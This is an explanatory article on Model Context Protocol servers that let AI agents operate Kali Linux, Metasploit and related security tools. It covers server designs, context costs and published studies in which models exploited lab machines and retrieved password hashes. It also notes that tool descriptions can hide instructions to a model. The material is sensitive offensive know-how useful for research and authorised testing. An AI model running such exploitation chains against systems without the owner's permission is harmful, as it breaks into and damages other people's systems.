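# Model Context Protocol servers for Kali, Metasploit, Burp and reverse-engineering tools

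## The protocol and the tools it connects

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to other software. To let language models use a piece of software, a programmer writes a small program, called an MCP server, that offers the software's functions in a standard form. Any AI application that supports the protocol can then use those functions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the protocol in November 2024. Most servers written since then are for programming and office work, and they search documents, query databases or open web pages. Since 2025, programmers have also written servers for security testing tools, including the Kali Linux collection, the Metasploit exploitation framework, the Burp Suite web proxy and the disassemblers Ghidra and IDA.

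Penetration testers use these tools to break into systems with the owner's permission, and criminals can use them without it. Until recently, both had to know how to operate the tools. The main question is how much changes when a model operates them instead. Answering it requires some knowledge of the protocol, which itself does fairly little.

### How a model calls a tool

A language model on its own only produces text. For it to look up a file, other software has to recognise the request in the model's output, fetch the file and return the contents to the model. MCP standardises part of that software.

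The architecture overview of the Model Context Protocol (2026) project distinguishes three participants. The host is the AI application that the user runs, for example a desktop assistant or a coding agent. The server is the program that offers the tools. The client is a component inside the host that holds the connection to one server, so a host with five servers runs five clients. (Writers on MCP often say "client" when they mean the host.)

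Suppose a user asks a desktop assistant when the lease on her flat runs out, and the lease is somewhere in her Documents folder. She has connected a filesystem server, which the host starts as an ordinary program on her own machine. A server can also run on someone else's machine, in which case the messages travel over the web in the same format.

The client asks the server for a list of its tools. The reply contains one entry per tool, and the entry for a file search might look like this:

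```json
{
  "name": "find_file",
  "description": "Find files in the Documents folder by name",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "pattern": { "type": "string", "description": "Part of the file name" }
    },
    "required": ["pattern"]
  }
}
```

The model reads the prose description to judge what the tool is for. The tool schema, which begins at `inputSchema`, is a machine-readable list of the tool's arguments and their types. This tool has one argument, a piece of text called `pattern`, which the model must supply.

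The host combines the tool definitions from all connected servers into one registry and gives them to the model along with the user's question. The definitions take up space in the model's context, the text it can consider at one time, and this adds up when several servers are connected. To reduce this, Anthropic offers a search function that loads a definition only when the model needs it. The company says this cuts context use by more than 85% in set-ups with several servers, according to Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias*.

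After reading a question about a lease and the description of a tool that finds files, the model chooses the tool and writes a tool call, a structured request with the name `find_file` and the argument "lease". The call is only text, and nothing touches the folder until the host intercepts the call and routes it to the right server. A careful host first shows the call to the user and waits for her consent. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the specification, says that tools are designed to be "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them by itself, and that a human "should" always be able to deny a call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation and "must" an obligation, so a host that runs every call without asking does not break the standard.

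Once the user agrees, the client sends the tool's name and arguments to the server. The server checks them, searches the folder and returns one line of text with the path of a file called `lease-2024.txt`. The host adds the line to the conversation, which puts it in the model's context. The model reads the line and calls a second tool to read the file. The text of the lease comes back the same way, and the model answers the question. An agent is a model that runs in such a loop, planning, calling tools and reading the results until it has finished.

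If the model had asked for a folder that does not exist, the server would have returned a result marked as an error, with a plain-language explanation. The Model Context Protocol maintainers recommend that hosts pass such explanations on to the model, which can often correct its arguments and try again. They consider the model less likely to recover from errors in the request itself, such as a call to a tool that the server does not have.

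Since the July 2026 version, the protocol has kept no record of earlier calls, so every request has to carry what the server needs to process it. A server that needs continuity between calls, for example to keep a web page or a database transaction open, returns an identifier that the model has to repeat in its next call. In their release announcement, the protocol's maintainers report that this works better than hidden session data because the model can see the identifier and carry it from tool to tool, but they publish no figures (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Metasploit depends on this kind of bookkeeping because it holds connections open to the machines it has broken into.

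In this exchange, the server opens the file rather than the model, using whatever rights the server has. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unsanctioned agents on company computers, quotes documentation saying that a local server "runs with your user account permissions" and a warning from the specification that "tools represent arbitrary code execution". The file search is harmless because its programmer wrote a tool that can only search. The protocol can also carry a typed tool that starts a network scan from named, checked arguments, or a passthrough tool whose one argument is a command line for the server to run. The protocol does not guarantee that a tool's description is honest, and a malicious programmer can hide instructions to the model in it.

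### Ten applications and fifty tools

Before MCP, developers built tools into each agent's scaffold, the software around a model that supplies its prompts, memory, loop and tool handling. OpenAI's function calling, introduced in 2023, gave models a structured way to request a tool, but the connectors were still tied to one vendor's system. Someone who had connected a port scanner to one scaffold had to redo the work for the next. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, gives this as the reason for the new standard, saying that every new data source required its own custom implementation.

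Connecting each of M applications to each of N tools takes M × N separate integrations without a common standard. If they share a protocol, each application has to support it once and each tool needs one server, for a total of M + N. For 10 applications and 50 tools, that reduces the total from 500 to 60.

The difference is larger still when adding one more application or tool. Without MCP, an eleventh application would need 50 new integrations and a fifty-first tool would need ten. With MCP, each would need one. The advantage disappears with small numbers. Two applications and two tools take four pieces of work either way, and a developer with a single application does slightly more work with the protocol. The value of MCP therefore depends on how many others have adopted it.

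The M + N figure somewhat overstates the protocol's benefit, because nobody wanted all 500 pairs and because hosts and servers can support different versions of the protocol. The Japanese trade outlet @IT, in *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, presents M + N as an idealisation that real systems approach.

Many security tools are command-line programs, and an agent with access to a shell, the program through which a computer takes typed commands, can already run all of them. For these tools, an MCP server may add order and convenience, but it adds little access. It probably adds more for programs that people normally use through a graphical window, such as Burp Suite and Ghidra. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) made a related point in a March 2026 blog post about the risk that an agent leaks data. They argued that an agent with an unrestricted shell runs that risk whether the shell came through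 MCP or with the host, and that MCP makes tools easier to combine, because users routinely put tools from several servers into one session.

### Release, adoption and governance

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created the protocol at Anthropic, which released it on 25 November 2024 with software development kits (SDKs, code libraries for building clients and servers) and support in its Claude desktop application. The first ready-made servers connected to Google Drive, Slack, GitHub, Git, the Postgres database and Puppeteer, a tool for controlling a browser. Most early adopters made programming tools. OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, adopted the protocol in March 2025, and Google announced in April that it would too. According to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code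 all supported it by December 2025, and more than 10,000 public servers were in active use.

With that announcement, Anthropic also gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had founded. The fund's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, but the people who already made the technical decisions still make them. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project wrote that the Linux Foundation "will not dictate the technical direction of MCP".

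The current version of the protocol is named for its release date, 2026-07-28. It removed sessions and the opening handshake between client and server, and a server that follows it may not work with an older client without a compatibility layer. Security servers from 2025 predate these changes. Features that the maintainers have marked for removal will keep working for at least twelve months. In November 2026, the two lead maintainers announced a fixed schedule of two releases a year (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*).

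Growth figures come mainly from the protocol's own sponsors. In December 2025 Anthropic counted 97 million monthly downloads of the Python and TypeScript SDKs. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol maintainers reported close to half a billion, but that count covered all the main SDKs. By late November Anthropic claimed more than 700 million. Diario TI reported that figure but noted that nobody had independently verified it. Downloads are almost certainly growing, but none of these figures measures the number of users, because automated systems download the same library repeatedly.

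### What the tools do

Downloads of a code library do not show what people connect with it. The best evidence on that is *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Stein searched GitHub and a registry called Smithery for MCP servers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Of 73,338 candidates, 19,388 were real servers with clearly described tools. They offered 177,436 tools, about nine each. Earlier surveys listed in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) had covered 1,899 and 8,060 servers.

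A language model then sorted the tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file, sending an email or clicking a button on a web page. Fourteen people each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's label in 81% of cases. About half of all published tools were perception tools, and 36% were action tools. Action tools' share of usage, however, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because people started using servers that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer.

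Stein could not observe tool calls, so the usage figure is based on monthly downloads from two public package registries, which covered 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth. It counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, so a popular browser server with many tools for clicking and typing raises the action share even if agents mostly use it to read pages. The figure excludes servers that run remotely. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. Later papers, including *Detecting Shadow AI*, repeat the 27% and 65% as shares of usage, but the data support only the narrower claim that the servers people install have shifted strongly towards ones that can act.

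Software development accounts for 67% of the published tools and 90% of server downloads, so the typical MCP user is technically skilled. The share was 80% in use counts from Smithery, which suggests that downloads overstate it a little. Coding agents now help write the servers, which also reduces the work needed for each of the N servers in the M + N argument. Stein found traces of AI assistance in 6% of new servers from January 2025 and 62% of those from February 2026.

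It is harder to tell from the study how many of the tools serve attackers or penetration testers, because its main categories follow a taxonomy of occupations that has no separate heading for security. GhidraMCP, a server for the disassembler Ghidra, appears as an example of scientific research and technical analysis.

### Security tools and the stages of a penetration test

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system, made to find its weaknesses. First, the owner and the testers agree in writing which machines the testers may attack and by what means. During reconnaissance, the testers gather information about the target, such as its domain names and its staff. Then they scan it to see which machines answer and what software runs on them, and look for weaknesses in that software. In the exploitation stage, they use a weakness to get in. Post-exploitation covers what an intruder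 does next, such as collecting passwords or moving to other machines on the network. Finally, the testers report to the owner. Textbooks divide these stages differently, and in practice testers go back and forth between them.

**Kali Linux** is a version of the Linux operating system that comes with several hundred security programs, either installed or ready to install. They cover every stage of a penetration test, from reconnaissance onwards.

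A **port scanner** is used in the scanning stage. Programs that accept network connections listen on numbered ports. The scanner sends messages to many ports on a machine and infers from the replies which are open. Nmap, the best-known port scanner, can often also identify the listening program and its version.

A **vulnerability scanner** then probes the software on a machine and compares the responses with a database of known weaknesses, most of which have a public identifier called a CVE number. It produces a list of possible weaknesses that somebody still has to check, because a program may report an old version number even after its vendor has fixed the flaw.

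**Metasploit** is a framework for exploitation and post-exploitation. It contains a large library of exploits, pieces of code that each take advantage of one weakness. The tester combines an exploit with a payload, the code that runs on the target once the exploit succeeds. A common payload opens a connection back to the tester, who can then give the target further commands.

**Burp Suite** is for testing websites and web applications. It works as a proxy between the tester's browser and the site, so that the tester can read every request, change it and send it again to see how the site reacts. Testers use it to map the site, find weaknesses and show that an attacker could exploit them.

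A **disassembler** turns a compiled program, which is stored as numbers, back into a list of processor instructions. Ghidra and IDA also include a decompiler, which produces approximate source code that is much easier to read. Analysts use these tools to study malicious software and to look for unknown weaknesses in programs whose source code they do not have. This work can help find weaknesses during a penetration test, but most tests do not include it.

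Stein's categories fit these tools only roughly. A port scan would count as perception because it reads information and changes nothing. But it sends traffic to somebody else's machine, and the owner may treat it as the start of an attack. Running an exploit is plainly action. A disassembler mostly reads, using a copy on the analyst's own disk.

Each stage also depends on the one before it. The port scan identifies a program and its version, the version helps identify a CVE that may apply, the CVE is used to find an exploit in Metasploit, and post-exploitation starts from the connection that the exploit opens. In an ordinary test, a person interprets each result and takes it to the next tool. When one host has servers for all of these tools, the results all enter the model's context, and the model does this work instead.

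## Servers for Kali Linux and collections of scanners

A model with a shell can already run most of the programs in Kali Linux, so an MCP server mainly changes how much routine work the model has to do. Like a human tester, the model may have to remember a program's options, pick out the important lines of its output, wait for slow scans and write down the results. Some public servers leave all of this to the model, while others do much of it in their own code. Most information about these servers comes from their developers, who often work alone.

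### One tool for any command

The simplest design is a single tool that passes commands to Kali. The *Kali MCP Server* page in Glama's directory of MCP servers describes a server whose main tool runs a command in a Kali container, an isolated copy of the system on the user's machine. Several of its other tools only start, stop and update the container.

With a tool that runs any command, the model has to supply the whole command line, including the program's name, its options and the target. It gets back the program's text output. This covers every command-line program in Kali, including ones the server's developer didn't know about, and the tool's definition takes up almost no context. The drawback is that the model has to handle the quirks of several hundred programs without help from the server.

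The best evidence on how long tool output can disrupt an agent comes from *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared 13 open-source penetration-testing agents and two general coding agents on 22 practice challenges and examined their logs. Few of these agents depend on MCP, but they run the same kinds of programs as MCP servers do, in much the same way. One agent tried a long series of user numbers on an administration page in a single call, and the session crashed because the result was longer than the model's context. Agents usually save space by condensing older messages, which doesn't help when one new message is too long.

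The software therefore has to shorten the output before the model receives it. AutoPentest, one of the agents the paper surveys, keeps only the first and last 3,000 characters of any output longer than 30,000, so an important line in the middle is lost. EnIGMA, another agent, saves long output to a file and has the model read it from there, which preserves everything but takes more calls.

Some programs also wait for the user to answer a prompt. The agent VulnBot called a program that it had earlier failed to install, and the system offered to install it and waited for a yes or no. VulnBot could read output but could not detect that the system was waiting for input, so it hung.

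Wrong options are harder to notice. If the model invents an option, the program normally returns an error and the model can try again. It is worse when the model slightly misinterprets a real option, because the output looks normal. For example, a scan of only the most common ports will miss a database listening on an unusual one, and a model that treats that scan as complete will not check the remaining ports.

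A bare passthrough server also keeps no record of the results. The open ports and passwords the model finds exist only in the conversation, and they are lost if the host shortens it carelessly. Peng and colleagues describe an agent, CHYing, that kept only the ten most recent messages when it condensed its history. In the harder challenges, it repeated its earlier work.

### One tool for each program

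The next design gives each program its own tool. The best-known example is mcp-kali-server, by the developer Wh0am123. Its README, in Glama's *MCP Kali Server*, lists ten programs, including Nmap, Metasploit, the web scanner Nikto and the password cracker John the Ripper. The server also has a passthrough tool for running raw commands.

The Kali Linux package page for *mcp-kali-server* (2025) lists an installed size of 56 KB. One part of the package runs on the Kali machine and executes commands, and the other translates between it and the host. By default, the first part accepts connections only from its own machine, and the README strongly advises against opening it to the network.

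*Kali & LLM* (Kali Linux, 2026) describes a trial of the package with Claude Desktop. The application ran on a Mac, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran in Anthropic's cloud, and Kali ran on a separate machine that the Mac reached by encrypted remote login. When the server first started, it warned that four programs were missing, including Nmap. The author had chosen a minimal installation of Kali, which doesn't include them. The server started anyway, so it would probably have offered a connecting model a port-scanning tool that couldn't run without Nmap.

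After installing the programs, the author asked for a port scan of a machine that the Nmap project keeps online for practice. Claude Desktop asked for permission, and the scan took 14 seconds. According to the log, Nmap also tried to identify the software behind each port, which the author had not requested. Either the model added that option or the server supplied it by default.

The trial shows that the parts work together, but a single scan of a machine provided for that purpose is very little evidence of how well the setup works for penetration testing. Kali Linux claims only that it is "a way" to do such testing, and some readers may reject it for privacy reasons. In a follow-up, Kali Linux tried the same idea offline, with a local model and a graphics card with 6 GB of memory.

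When a server has a separate tool for each program, the model doesn't have to name the program and the server can supply sensible defaults, so the model may need to give only a target. How much more this design helps depends on how the arguments are defined. cyberillo's *Kali MCP Server* has 21 tools with named arguments, but every argument is plain text, even the number of network packets to capture. Its Nmap tool accepts a string of options that the model has to write itself, and its Metasploit tool takes all its settings in one string, in a format the README describes. Checking a call against the tool schema can therefore confirm that the model sent text, but not that the text makes sense.

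The result is still ordinary program output, so it can still fill the model's context. Slow scans can also time out. Requests through the mcp-kali-server bridge time out after 300 seconds unless the user changes the setting, and cyberillo's server allows 300 seconds for most programs and 600 or more for heavy ones. A scan of all 65,535 ports on each of 256 addresses, a common size for a small office network, covers nearly 17 million ports, so it would have to check about 56,000 ports a second to finish in 300 seconds. Nmap normally skips addresses where nothing answers, but a thorough scan of even a modest network can easily exceed the limit. The model then gets an error and may start the same scan again.

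When cyberillo's server runs in a container, programs that listen to network traffic may capture nothing from outside the container and report no error, according to the server's README. The output the model receives then looks like that of a quiet network.

### Typed tools, parsed output and stored results

A typed design moves more of the work into the server. The model fills in named arguments such as a target, a port range or a user name, and the server builds the command. When the program finishes, a parser, a piece of code that extracts particular facts from text, turns the output into a fixed structure. The result of a port scan might then look like this:

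```json
{
  "host": "192.0.2.15",
  "ports": [
    { "port": 22, "state": "open", "service": "ssh" },
    { "port": 443, "state": "open", "service": "https" }
  ]
}
```

The developer puffert claims that *Kali MCP Server* has 72 typed tools of this kind and presents it as a replacement for "the official mcp-kali-server", which Kali distributes but Wh0am123 wrote. According to puffert, the older server has only 12 tools, all generic passthroughs that return raw terminal text.

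The number 12 is plausible, because ten programs and the raw-command tool make eleven, and a health check that appears in Kali's log may be the twelfth. The description is less fair, because the same log shows the scan request going to an address reserved for Nmap. According to its README, mcp-kali-server provides "structured outputs", while puffert says it returns raw text. Both could be true if the server wraps the program's text in a structured reply without parsing it.

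Of the 72 tools, ten manage stored results, three manage background jobs, and eleven operate a remote desktop, for example by moving the mouse or taking a screenshot. Of the remaining 48, one runs any shell command, and another accepts any command for Sliver, a framework for controlling machines that the tester has already broken into.

The more useful difference is probably that puffert's server records results, such as a machine found by a scan or a password recovered by a cracking program. The model can retrieve a full overview at any time, even after the host condenses the conversation, and can save the record to a file and load it in a later session. This helps only if the model consults the record. Peng and colleagues found that structured records were an advantage in long tasks, but they also saw an agent fail a challenge because it never returned to information it had found on the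 home page.

For slow scans, the server can start a background job and immediately return an identifier. The model does something else and later uses the identifier to request the result. The July 2026 version of the protocol relies on the same method for continuity between calls. If a job still runs out of time, the server returns whatever the program had printed by then.

The server also cuts off any output at 200 KB. At about four characters per token (the word fragments used to measure a model's context), that is around 50,000 tokens, or a quarter of a 200,000-token context. The limit prevents a crash, but a few calls with long outputs could still leave little room for anything else.

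Parsing can discard useful information, because a parser keeps only what its author expected to matter. Peng and colleagues give an example, although it concerns a scaffold rather than an MCP server. Tinyctfer, an agent based on the coding tool Claude Code, makes the model test websites through Python scripts instead of typing commands. After one failed attempt, it recorded only that the site had blocked the input. Claude Code with an ordinary Kali terminal kept the site's reply, which showed what had triggered the block, and the model could use that to plan its next attempt.

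Parsers can also break when a program's output changes. Of the 14 parsers in puffert's server, only those for Nmap and the web scanner ffuf have names that refer to a machine-readable format. Several of the others read text meant for people, whose layout may change in a new version of the program. The project has 54 automated tests to catch such errors. The README gives no results comparing a model's success with this server and with mcp-kali-server. The instructions puffert supplies tell the model to prefer the typed tools to the general command tool, presumably because it does not always do so by itself.

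### HexStrike AI and the cost of a large catalogue

HexStrike AI offers the most tools. Its README, in Ecosyste.ms' *HexStrike AI MCP Agents v6.0*, claims that AI agents can run more than 150 security tools through it. Muhammad Osama, a security researcher who uses the name 0x4m4, made it, according to the blog joshuaberkowitz.us. Like mcp-kali-server, it has a local server that runs the security tools and a set of MCP tools that the host connects to.

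Unlike the others, its server also helps decide what to run. SourcePulse's *hexstrike-ai* describes an "Intelligent Decision Engine" that analyses a target, selects tools and chains them into attacks. Specialised agents handle particular jobs, such as bug bounty hunting. The names give little indication of how well the engine or the agents work. The design could help a weak model that does not know which scanner to use. The benefit to a strong model is less clear, since it already has to make the same choices and may know more about the target than the engine does.

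The project has attracted a lot of interest. Ecosyste.ms counted 6,161 GitHub stars, which are users' bookmarks, on 19 January 2026, and Beam's *0x4m4/hexstrike-ai* later counted about 8,800. Stars don't measure use, and upkeep is harder to judge. In January the code had not changed since 6 November 2025 and 59 issues were open, but Pinokio's *hexstrike-ai* dates the latest update to 27 April 2026. Beam counts only two contributors, which is few people to keep up with changes in 150 programs.

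A catalogue of this size also takes up context. Suppose that each tool definition takes 200 tokens, including the name, the description and the schema. Then

150 tools × 200 tokens = 30,000 tokens

are gone before the user has typed anything. On the same assumption, 72 tools take 14,400 tokens, 21 take 4,200 and a single passthrough takes 200. The true figure depends on the tools. A tool with one argument may need half as many tokens, while puffert's tool for NetExec, a program that tests logins across a Windows network, has at least eleven arguments and probably needs several times as many.

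A catalogue of 30,000 tokens takes up 15% of a 200,000-token context and only 3% of a one-million-token context. But if the host loads the full catalogue, the model has to process it at every step. Over 100 steps, the definitions add up to three million input tokens, although many model providers charge less for repeated text. In Peng and colleagues' example of a single agent, the total input grows from about 10,000 tokens early in a challenge to about 40,000 later. Adding a 30,000-token catalogue would quadruple the early figure.

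Extra tools might justify the tokens their definitions use if they led to more successful attacks. Peng and colleagues tested this by running the agent CyberStrikeAI once with 115 tools and once with 30. It scored 58 with the larger set and 55 with the smaller one, while the best agent in their main comparison scored 88. They attributed the difference between the two runs to chance. At 200 tokens each, the additional 85 definitions would have taken 17,000 tokens.

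The logs show that with the full set, the agent used more specialised tools as the challenges became harder, and it solved one hard challenge. With the small set, it wrote more Python code to replace the missing tools but solved none of the hard challenges. However, the agent solved one medium-difficulty challenge with the small set that it failed with the full set. In the failed run, it spent most of its attempts on basic tools and never called a program in the catalogue made for that kind of flaw.

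I would be cautious about generalizing from a single agent, particularly as the main experiments used DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2, which several other models outperformed in the same paper. The challenges also came from a collection in which web flaws are prominent, so many network tools would have been of no use. A larger catalogue might help more in a test of a company network. Still, the result gives little reason to choose a server by the number of tools it advertises.

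 Advertised numbers are not always consistent either. Lakshmikanthan, in *MCP Kali Server*, claims "55+" tools in one sentence and "25+" a few lines later.

### Finding tools on demand

The obvious remedy is to show the model a tool's definition only when it needs it. Playbooks' *kali mcp server* describes a server where the model fetches a list of the available tools, inspects the one it wants and then runs it. If a list of 150 names with short descriptions takes 15 tokens per entry, and five full definitions take 200 tokens each, the total is 3,250 tokens instead of 30,000. This saving of 89% is in line with the reduction of more than 85% that Anthropic claims for its own search function. The drawback is one or two extra calls before the first use of each tool.

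Another way to save space is a general dispatcher, a single tool that takes a program's name and a set of parameters. An adaptation of mcp-kali-server on Glama has a dispatcher alongside a dedicated Nmap tool and a raw-command tool. The catalogue stays short however many programs the dispatcher covers, but the model has to supply valid parameters without a schema for each program.

Peng and colleagues also describe "skills", which package a sequence of steps, such as a common attack on Windows passwords, as one reusable unit. The agent starts with only a short summary of each skill and loads the full instructions when a task needs them. PentestGPT-v2, an agent that uses skills, includes fallbacks for when the preferred program fails. Another system, PTFusion, divides its tools between separate MCP servers for reconnaissance and attack, so each part of the agent gets only the tools for its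 own stage.

Servers can also load documentation on demand. Glama's *Kali Tools MCP Server* describes a server that looks up instructions and command syntax for more than 600 Kali tools. This could prevent many wrong command options while using little context.

All of these methods except the division by stage depend on the model starting a search when it needs one, and the evidence suggests that it often doesn't. Several of the agents that Peng and colleagues tested had a searchable knowledge base. One of the best, LuaN1ao, completed a search in only half of its 44 runs, and searches never made up more than 1.8% of the calls in a run. Models may search for tools more readily than for background knowledge, because they cannot act without a tool. But if the host also provides a shell, the model can skip the search and type a command from memory.

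### The main public servers

Kali has added an MCP server to its package repositories in three consecutive releases. According to Kali Linux (2025), mcp-kali-server arrived in version 2025.3 and HexStrike AI in version 2025.4. Kali Linux (2026) announced the third, MetasploitMCP, in version 2026.1. The release history from Kali Linux dates these versions to 23 September 2025, 12 December 2025 and 24 March 2026. Users still have to install the packages themselves, but they can get them from a source that many testers already trust.

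Small projects with nearly identical names are common outside these repositories. Glama's *Kali MCP Server*, for example, describes one by k3nn3dy-ai with a claimed 35 tools in a container. The tool counts in the table are the developers' own.

| Server | Maintainer | First release | Tools covered | Design | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mcp-kali-server | Wh0am123 | In Kali since September 2025 | 10 programs and any command | One tool per program, plus a passthrough | Kali package; adoption unknown |
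| HexStrike AI | Muhammad Osama | 2025; in Kali since December | More than 150 | Large catalogue with a decision engine | Kali package; about 8,800 stars; updated April 2026 |
| Kali MCP Server | puffert | Undated | 72 tools, including bookkeeping | Typed tools, parsed output, stored results | Public; adoption unknown |
| Kali MCP Server | cyberillo | Undated | 21 | One tool per program, text output | Public; adoption unknown |
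| Kali MCP Server | k3nn3dy-ai | Undated | 35 | Collection of tools in a container | Public; adoption unknown |
| MCP Kali Server | Lakshmikanthan | Undated | "55+" or "25+" | Collection with several AI interfaces | Public; adoption unknown |

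## Servers for Metasploit

Metasploit already has most of what a typed MCP server needs. Each exploit is a module with a name, a description, a list of settings and references to the weakness it uses. Other modules scan machines or collect information from a machine the tester has already broken into. The library has about 4,500 exploit, auxiliary and post-exploitation modules, according to Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework 6.5 Released* (2026). Other programs can search the library, run modules and get structured data back through Metasploit's remote programming interface. An MCP server built on this interface needs few of the parsers that make some Kali servers fragile.

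Servers for Metasploit offer a small number of tools that work on the whole library, and the model searches for the module it needs. One tool per module would be impractical because, at the earlier estimate of 200 tokens per definition, 4,500 tools would take 900,000 tokens.

### The community server and the official one

MetasploitMCP, the server that Kali added in March 2026, comes from the developer GH05TCREW. Ecosyste.ms dates its repository to 13 April 2025, less than five months after the protocol's release. Its README, *Metasploit MCP Server*, lists twelve tools. Two search for exploits and payloads, three run modules, and one saves a payload as a file. Three more manage sessions, Metasploit's open connections to the machines it has broken into. The rest manage background jobs and listeners, the processes that wait for new connections. The README tells users to review every command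 before it runs, but it describes no setting that stops the model from launching an exploit, so any such control has to come from the host.

*MCP server for Metasploit Framework via pymetasploit3*, on PyPI, has a less selective design that turns all the functions of an existing Python library for Metasploit into tools.

Rapid7, the company that maintains Metasploit, started more cautiously. Its first official server, announced in May 2026, had eight read-only tools, which let a model search for modules and look up machines, services and weaknesses in Metasploit's database. In June, Rapid7 added a way to start the server inside a running Metasploit console, so that a model can help a tester who is already at work (*Weekly Metasploit Update*, 2026). Version 6.5 followed in July with 16 tools, including one that runs modules.

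Twelve of the 16 tools are still read-only. The other four run a module, check whether a target is vulnerable, send input to a session and end a session. Metasploit's documentation calls these four "dangerous tools", and they stay off unless the operator enables them in the server's settings. The vulnerability check is included presumably because it sends traffic to the target, even though it exploits nothing. Rapid7 describes this setting as a way to keep a human in control of all offensive actions. However, it enables all four tools together, and the server then requires no further confirmation before each exploit.

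The official server runs each module as a background job, as puffert's Kali server does with slow scans, and the model can check whether the job is waiting, running, finished or failed. In a session, the model sends input with one call and reads the output with another. The server doesn't store that output, so the host may have to combine several partial reads.

Metasploit's database can serve as the same kind of record that puffert's server keeps, but the tools that read the database fail if it is not running. Rapid7's announcement outlines how a model might use such a record to open a session, but includes no test results.

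### What the model still has to decide

With these tools, the model does not have to write an exploit or remember the exact name of one. *APT-Agent* (2026) connected GPT-4o to Metasploit without MCP and found in early runs that the model was most likely to invent module names in the exploitation stage. It then added a component that looks up real, highly rated modules in Metasploit's database. A search tool can prevent the same error if the model uses it.

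The model still has to decide which weakness is worth trying. If a search returns several exploits, it has to pick one, choose a payload for the target's operating system and processor, and fill in settings such as network addresses. If the attempt fails, it has to work out whether the exploit was wrong, a setting was wrong, or the target was never vulnerable. Once a session is open, Metasploit carries out the commands, but the model has to work out which ones will help.

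Checking a call against the schema does little to improve these choices. The official server accepts a module's settings as a flat list of names and values. It checks that the names have a valid form and the values are not too long, but a well-formed address may still belong to the wrong machine.

Metasploit itself can automate a few decisions. Some exploits automatically check the target before they run. Version 6.5 also has a new kind of Linux payload that detects the target's processor type and then downloads matching code, so neither a person nor a model has to guess the type in advance. In Rapid7's demonstration, the same payload worked on machines with three different kinds of processor.

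### PentestMCP and two vulnerabilities from 2017

*PentestMCP* (Ezetta and Feng, 2025) recorded how models make these decisions. Its toolkit has four servers with ten tools in total. The servers for Nmap, Nuclei (a vulnerability scanner) and curl (a program that sends web requests) have one tool each, and the Metasploit server has seven. Four of the seven look up exploits, the details of an exploit, the payloads that fit it, and the details of a payload. The other three launch an exploit, list the open sessions and run a command in a session.

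The researchers tested the toolkit on two laboratory machines. One ran a version of Apache Struts, a web application framework, with the flaw that attackers used to break into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The other was a Windows 7 machine from the training site TryHackMe, with a file-sharing flaw that the EternalBlue exploit targets. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks also used EternalBlue in 2017. In both prompts, the researchers gave the agent its own address and the target's, and told it to look for security issues and try to exploit them. In the Struts prompt, they also asked for the password file and said that the agent had permission.

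Claude Opus 4 completed the Struts task in eleven tool calls. A port scan found a web server, and the model identified a Struts application on it. A Nuclei scan then returned several CVEs, and the model chose one and searched Metasploit for a matching exploit. Ezetta and Feng note that the choice of CVE varied from run to run.

Before launching the exploit, the model read its description, looked up the compatible payloads and checked the settings of the one it chose. The exploit worked the first time. The model then listed the sessions to find the new one's number and used that session to read the password file. It also fetched the file in which Linux stores password hashes (scrambled forms of the passwords) and checked which account it was using, which was root, the administrator's account. The lines the paper reproduces from the hash file have asterisks in place of hashes.

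On the Windows machine, GPT-5 followed much the same path, but checked for the flaw with a second, more specific Nmap scan instead of Nuclei. When it first tried to launch the exploit, it left out the required field for the exploit's settings. The server's schema check rejected the call before anything reached the target and returned an error that named the missing field. GPT-5 looked up the exploit again and repeated the launch with the field included, which opened a session. The paper shows the field as empty in the successful call, but the exploit needs at least the target's address, so the paper presumably omits the contents to save space. GPT-5 gained access to Windows' most powerful local account and obtained a list of password hashes.

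### Four models compared

Ezetta and Feng also tried four other models on both machines, with access to all four servers.

| Model | Target | Identified the flaw | Exploited it | Tool calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Struts | Yes | Yes | 4 | 26,144 |
| o3 | EternalBlue | Yes | Yes | 13 | 60,732 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Struts | Yes | Yes | 7 | 27,345 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EternalBlue | Yes | Yes | 12 | 61,942 |
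| Grok 4 | Struts | Yes | No | 3 | 13,174 |
| Grok 4 | EternalBlue | Yes | No | 3 | 3,403 |
| GPT-4o | Struts | Yes | No | 9 | 54,827 |
| GPT-4o | EternalBlue | No | No | 8 | 53,282 |

The models identified the right flaw in seven of the eight cases and exploited it in four. On Struts, GPT-4o chose an ARM payload for an x64 target. Schema validation would not catch this error, because the payload's name is valid. Opus 4 avoided the problem by choosing a payload that runs through the target's command shell and does not depend on the processor. On the Windows machine, GPT-4o misidentified the flaw and launched the wrong exploit.

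Grok 4 recognised the Windows flaw but did not find a suitable exploit in Metasploit. GPT-5 found one there with a single search, so the problem was probably Grok 4's search terms or how it read the results. Ezetta and Feng do not explain why Grok 4 failed on Struts. It made only three calls on each machine, and the published figures do not show whether it was unable to continue or declined to.

Because o3 exploited Struts without using the Metasploit server, its success is not evidence that the server helps. After identifying the flaw, o3 wrote its own exploit and sent it with the curl tool. It needed three fewer calls than Gemini 2.5 Flash but used nearly as many tokens. The flaw is in how Struts handles one part of a web request, and exploits for it had been public for years, so o3 may have known one from its training data. An exploit library is less valuable to a model that can write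 the exploit itself. EternalBlue is much harder to write from memory, so a ready-made version probably saves more work.

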